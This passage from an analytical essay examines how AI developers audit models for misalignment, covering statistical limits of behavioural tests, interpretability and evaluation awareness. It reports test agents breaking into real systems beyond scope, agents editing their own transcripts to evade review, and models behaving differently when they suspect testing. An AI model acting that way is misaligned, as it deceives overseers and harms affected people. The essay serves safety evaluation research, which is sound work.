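Behavioural tests are much better evidence against pervasive misalignment than against context-dependent misalignment, because even a very large number of tests can miss a rare trigger. Anthropic is therefore less confident in its Claim 4, that the expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. It also lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

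Mowshowitz points out that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model might never misbehave in a test but often misbehave in real use. More test transcripts would not help then, because they would all come from situations in which the model behaves well.

He makes a similar objection to the claim that the list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient (Claim 7). He thinks that dealing with the eight dangers is good evidence about other dangers only if nobody had prepared for the eight, as with a held-out test set. Anthropic listed them to prepare for them, so it is probably better defended against them than against unlisted dangers, which in statistical terms are missing not at random.

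#### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its individual claims implied a very low risk from the dangers it covered, but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

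This is a kind of sensitivity analysis, since Anthropic changed the verdict to allow for errors in its own argument. But it didn't say how likely strong covert capabilities would have to be before the rating rose again.

By August, the wording had also become more careful. A heading in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which is an absence claim. The August subclaim about the alignment assessment is only that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", which is easier to defend.

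An outside review did little to test the evidence itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by the evaluator METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the report can find gaps in its reasoning but can't draw transcripts at random and score them again. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

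### An audit that counts what it covered

Anthropic's search for security incidents comes closer to a statistician's idea of an audit. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It found them in stages:

- an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents;
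- in August, staff who were assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it;
- Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

The last search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The missed set is like households left off a surveyor's address list. The fourth incident wasn't among the 141,000 transcripts, so reviewing them more carefully would not have revealed it. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked Anthropic the right questions, namely which models, dates and types of test the reviewed runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

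For the wider search, Anthropic reports the population and the rule for selecting what to review. The search also found all four incidents that staff already knew about, which is a partial check on its detection rate. But four incidents are too few to establish a high rate, since a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. The investigators also knew what these four looked like when they designed the search, so the detection rate for unfamiliar incidents could be lower still.

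Planting artificial incidents would give a better estimate. If Anthropic planted 100 realistic ones and the search found them all, the detection rate for incidents of that kind would be at least 97%, with 95% confidence. Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag would be less useful. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, up to 0.1% of the 472 million, or 472,000 transcripts, could still contain one.

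The search could not cover tests run by others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the August Risk Report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, says that this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In August, these runs were evidence that Anthropic knew about and could count but had not examined, which is the easiest kind of gap to report.

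### When a state is "absent from the readouts"

For internals, the most informative published figure is probably one from the system card for Mythos 5.2. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes how Anthropic produced it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10:

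- 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts";
- 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak, or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does;
- 6 or more means that the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action.

Evaluation awareness here means that the model treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on this measure in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

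Anthropic's wording for a score of 1 is exact because it refers to the readouts, which are what the tools produced and the investigator looked at. A state could be missing from the readouts and still be in the model. It might be active at a layer or token that the tools did not read, or lie in the reconstruction error. The investigator might also overlook it, or the judge might fail to connect it to a choice.

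In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a technique that is selective by design and shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words. They found that these concepts form a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Such a technique could miss a reaction to test-like prompts if the model has learned it so thoroughly that it never becomes available for report.

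#### Correcting the 43%

Let p be the true share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice. Let d be the chance that such a transcript scores 6 or more, and e the chance that any other transcript does. Then

0.43 = dp + e(1 − p), so p = (0.43 − e) ÷ (d − e)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The rates in this table are invented.

| Detection rate (d) | False alarms (e) | True share (p) |
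|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 43% |
| 80% | 0% | 54% |
| 60% | 0% | 72% |
| 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% | 38% |

If there are no false alarms and the detection rate is unknown, the true share could be anything from 43% to 100%. With enough false alarms, it could be below 43%.

The comparison between models has the same weakness. If the tools detected 60% of cases in Opus 5.5 and 72% in Mythos 5.2, the true share would be about 60% in both, and the measured rise from 36% to 43% would come entirely from better tools. If the tools instead detected a smaller share of cases in Mythos 5.2 than in Opus 5.5, the true rise would be larger than 7 points.

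The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, isn't comparable with the series because it measures something broader. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of published findings, reports that Anthropic's internal analysis found that this model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. That figure counts transcripts whether or not the suspicion affected a choice.

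cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card leaves the prevalence of awareness unclear, and this is a fair criticism. Transcripts where the model recognizes a test but acts no differently fall in the band from 2 to 5, together with transcripts where the evidence is merely weak. Publishing the number of transcripts at every score would help, though it still wouldn't separate those two groups.

#### What a bound would need

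Anthropic could narrow the range by drawing a random sample of the transcripts that scored below 6 and studying them much more thoroughly. Suppose it studied 100 and found that awareness had shaped a choice in 20. Applying that 20% rate to the remaining 57% of transcripts would add about 11 points, for a total of about 54%. Allowing for sampling error, the total would lie between about 50% and 60%, provided that the original 43% contained no false alarms.

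This limit would cover only what the more thorough study can detect. Researchers would need cases with known answers to measure how much it detects. They could take transcripts where the model wrote down its suspicion, hide the written reasoning from the investigator, and count how often the readouts reveal the suspicion. This might overstate the detection rate for unwritten suspicions, since a thought the model writes down is probably easier to find in its activations.

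#### Does the awareness change the result?

Even if a developer knew the precise share of transcripts in which a model suspects a test, it would not know how far to adjust its safety test results. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts when it suspects a test and 3% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 43% of transcripts, the measured rate would be about 2.1%, below the 3% rate without suspicion. If suspicion instead raised misbehaviour to 5%, the measured rate would be about 3.9%, and the model would look worse than it is.

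Awareness of being evaluated can make a model behave better or worse. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions. It contrasts this with work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which the Gemini model behaved less ethically when it took an artificial scenario to be a puzzle or a test of skill.

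Comparing transcripts that show suspicion of a test with those that don't can mislead, because the most extreme scenarios may provoke both suspicion and misbehaviour. It is better to change the model's awareness of the test and keep the scenario the same. Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6 by suppressing directions in the model's activations that represent this awareness. In a passage that Ivanov quotes, the company reports that suppressing one moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a rate above that of Claude Opus 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other directions, including random ones, had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result.

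The experiment covers only the awareness that those directions carry. If suppressing a direction raised misbehaviour from 2% to 3%, and that direction carried half of the effect, removing all of the awareness would raise the rate to 4%, but nobody knows the real fraction. For Mythos 5.2, cheema finds little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. It aims to explain what each method can reveal and where it falls short. None of its headings mentions a method for reading activations, which suggests that OpenAI relies less on model internals than Anthropic does.

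Investigators also appear not to have used model internals when examining OpenAI's most serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at the company broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on the incident and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' own written reasoning.

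That evidence also had a coverage problem. The agents had looked for ways to edit their transcripts, and METR found small successful edits in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. That figure counts only the edits METR detected, and METR said it couldn't rule out having missed better ones. Nobody could go back and read the activations either. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't.

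Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro gave only a brief overview of tests and often left out the results. He added that Anthropic's much longer card sometimes did this too. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have been more forthcoming about the limits of their tools. Henry quotes their December 2025 view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working in complex environments.

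### Can interpretability rule out a danger?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the optimistic view in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Developers could then rule out dangers that good behaviour in tests can't exclude. The scan wouldn't have to identify every feature in the model if it reliably detected the dangerous ones.

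How much a clean scan is worth depends on its detection rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If the scan would reveal such a goal 90% of the time and reveals nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If a scan would reveal a hidden goal only 15% of the time, the best rate an AI auditor with an NLA achieved in the hidden-objective game, then finding nothing lowers the chance that the model has such a goal only to about 8.6%. That result should hardly change a release decision, though a clean result from a scan much more likely to reveal the goal could.

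Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in the same year that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. His reasons include errors in current tools and the difficulty of telling whether something is absent or the tools have missed it. He still thinks interpretability is useful as one layer of protection among several. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and internal audits miss 50%, using both would miss 10%, provided their failures are independent. If the internal audit misses every dangerous model that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing. The two are likely to share failures if they use the same prompts, since those prompts could omit a rare trigger.

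Nanda's team also changed how it judges its own work. Its December 2025 statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, proposed testing tools on practical tasks with measurable results and trying simple methods first. These tests guard against appealing explanations that don't help anyone find a problem. They can also provide the detection rate that Amodei's scan would need, but only for problems like those in the tests, and a tool could pass every test while leaving most of a model unexamined.

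Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved some way towards this position. Lindsey writes that the team once focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has prioritised work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misalignment that models don't express in words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One of his reasons also strengthens the case for reading internals, because the behavioural layer may miss more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

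Amodei and Nanda disagree mostly about how high the detection rate can become. Neither view justifies claiming today that a problem is absent, since no published test shows a detection rate near 90% for subtle problems that nobody planted.

### What an audit could report

Some researchers proposed in 2026 that interpretability papers disclose their identification assumptions, the assumptions needed to draw one conclusion from the data instead of several. Readers need to see these assumptions because two models can have identical audit results but very different numbers of harmful features, as Models A and B do. Others proposed that findings be auditable, so that someone outside the original team can check them. For a score such as the 43%, an outside evaluator could draw transcripts at random, rerun the tools and score the results without knowing the original scores.

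Those proposals and the statistical methods for missing data suggest six things an audit should report. The last column gives the entries for the invented audit.

| Item | What to report | Invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | What the verdict covers, and what could not be listed | 100,000 features, of which 15,000 may have no latent |
| Coverage | The share examined, by each available measure | 20% of features |
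| Selection | How features came to be examined, and why others were not | 60% of common features and 10% of rare ones |
| Detection rate | Success at recognizing known problems, for each kind of problem | 60%, say |
| Bounds | The range with no assumptions, then with each assumption added | 0.04% to 80.04%; up to 1.64% with a cap of ten times the examined rate |
| Tipping point | The smallest error in the assumptions that changes the verdict | 2.9 times the examined rate, or 1.6 after correcting for detection |

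(The bounds assume that the auditors judged every examined feature correctly.)

For a real model, the coverage entry could include the unexplained variance with and without the dominant direction, the replacement loss, and the share of latents that anyone read. Each would be measured both on ordinary text and on the kind of text the verdict is about.

No published interpretability audit appears to report all six. Anthropic's transcript search comes closest on population and selection, and its experiments with planted objectives provide detection rates for particular tools. The August Risk Report discusses what would happen if its assumptions failed, but only qualitatively. A developer could combine these pieces without any new science, although measuring detection rates for several kinds of problem would take a lot of work.

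The population is the hardest entry to fill in because researchers disagree about whether a model has a definite number of features. Auditors can avoid this problem by making claims about things they can count. For example, "Awareness of a test shaped a choice in 50% to 60% of these transcripts" is a claim about a known population that auditors can sample. However, it doesn't cover situations unlike those in the transcripts.

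Full disclosure could also do harm. If a developer published its search terms and the problems it planted, they might end up in the training data of later models, and a capable model might use them to avoid detection. The developer could reduce this risk by giving the details to outside evaluators and publishing only the results, but then the public would have to trust the evaluators.

A table of numbers can also make a weak audit look rigorous. The best protection is to treat a verdict as uncertain if a plausible assumption would overturn it, which is one of the National Research Council's options for drug trials. Anthropic did something similar in the card for Mythos 5.1. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation, but the company classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people.
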